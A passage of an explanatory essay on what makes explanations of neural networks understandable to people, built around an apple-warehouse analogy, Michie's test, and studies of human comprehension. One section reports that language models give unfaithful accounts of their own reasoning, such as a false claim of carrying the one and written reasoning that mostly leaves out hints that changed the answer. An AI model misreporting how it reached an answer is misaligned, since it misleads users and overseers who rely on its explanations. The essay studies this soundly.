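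Ben fails Michie's test because he doesn't know how soft is too soft. If someone repairs the wall, Anna fails it too, since her formula will keep rejecting apples in blue crates that are now safe. But the network will make the same mistake, so she will still predict its verdicts.

The warehouse manager needs someone like Anna to sort this month's apples and someone like Ben to plan the next warehouse. Anyone deciding whether to trust the network needs to know about the crates.

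### Convincing explanations that are wrong

If the network could generate explanations of its own decisions, it might generate one that cites soft skin and signs of damp. Ben would find this convincing because it agrees with what he knows about apples, but it would be false, because the network responds to blue crates.

Language models do give false accounts of this kind. Claude did so when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. A child who learned carrying from that answer would get better at addition, so the explanation could pass Michie's test. It might also pass a prediction test, because carrying gives the same answer as Claude's own method whenever Claude is right. Predictions based on carrying would be wrong only for the sums Claude gets wrong, which are the ones that someone relying on Claude most needs to predict.

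Anthropic tested this more widely in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers slipped hints into exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. The same two models wrote explanations for the circuit study, but that task was safer because experts could read the logic program being explained and catch mistakes.

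A model can misdescribe how it works without being deceptive. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but often can't state the grammar they follow. They suggest questioning a model while researchers switch parts of it on and off, then comparing its answers with what changes. For example, if Claude really carried the one, disabling the path that works out the last digit should predictably affect the rest of the sum. This is a proposal, and they accept that conversation is a poor way to find out whether a model is deceiving people. Studying its internals directly may be better for that.

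People are also bad at judging whether they have understood something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how each one works, the participants rated their understanding lower. They had mistaken familiarity for knowledge of the mechanism. A reader given a fluent explanation of a network could easily make the same mistake, and asking whether the explanation was clear won't reveal it.

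Asking people which explanations they like is no more reliable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that experiments in four subject areas found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules. In the circuit study, some people seemed to learn better from short texts, so the explanation people choose may not be the one that teaches them most.

Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for human learners while researchers develop teaching methods, because trials with people are slow and expensive. The circuit study gives reason for caution, since the models' ratings didn't predict what people would learn. A model that simulates a student may be a better guide than one that gives ratings, but researchers would have to check it against real students.

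### Good enough for whom?

The same explanation can work for one person and fail for another. In the Island Game study, people recruited online rarely described more than two parts of the three-move strategy, while cognitive science students described up to four. De Regt defines intelligibility so that it depends on the skills of the scientists who use a theory. Kim and colleagues want language models to keep track of what each learner already knows and adapt to it, as a good tutor does.

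A good explanation for one expert may be one that nobody else can follow, but a research community needs one that still works after it has been passed on. Brinkmann and colleagues identify three conditions for a machine's strategy to last in a human population. It must be hard enough to find that people wouldn't have discovered it on their own, easy enough to learn, and clearly better than what they did before. A community can also divide up the work, so that one person knows about mould and another about the formula, but then somebody has to notice when the two disagree, for example about apples in blue crates after the repair.

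Deciding which tools the learner may use is harder. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehension as what people can do with a rule after putting it away, which excludes even a written copy. That seems too strict, because scientists look things up all the time. In the pilot study, about a third of the students made notes as they worked. But if learners may use any tool, anyone can pass by running the network.

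A reasonable compromise is to allow notes and calculators but not the network. Even then, Anna could pass Michie's test with a formula so long that she was in effect running the network by hand. The test would also need a question her formula can't answer, such as what will happen to the apples once the wall is dry.
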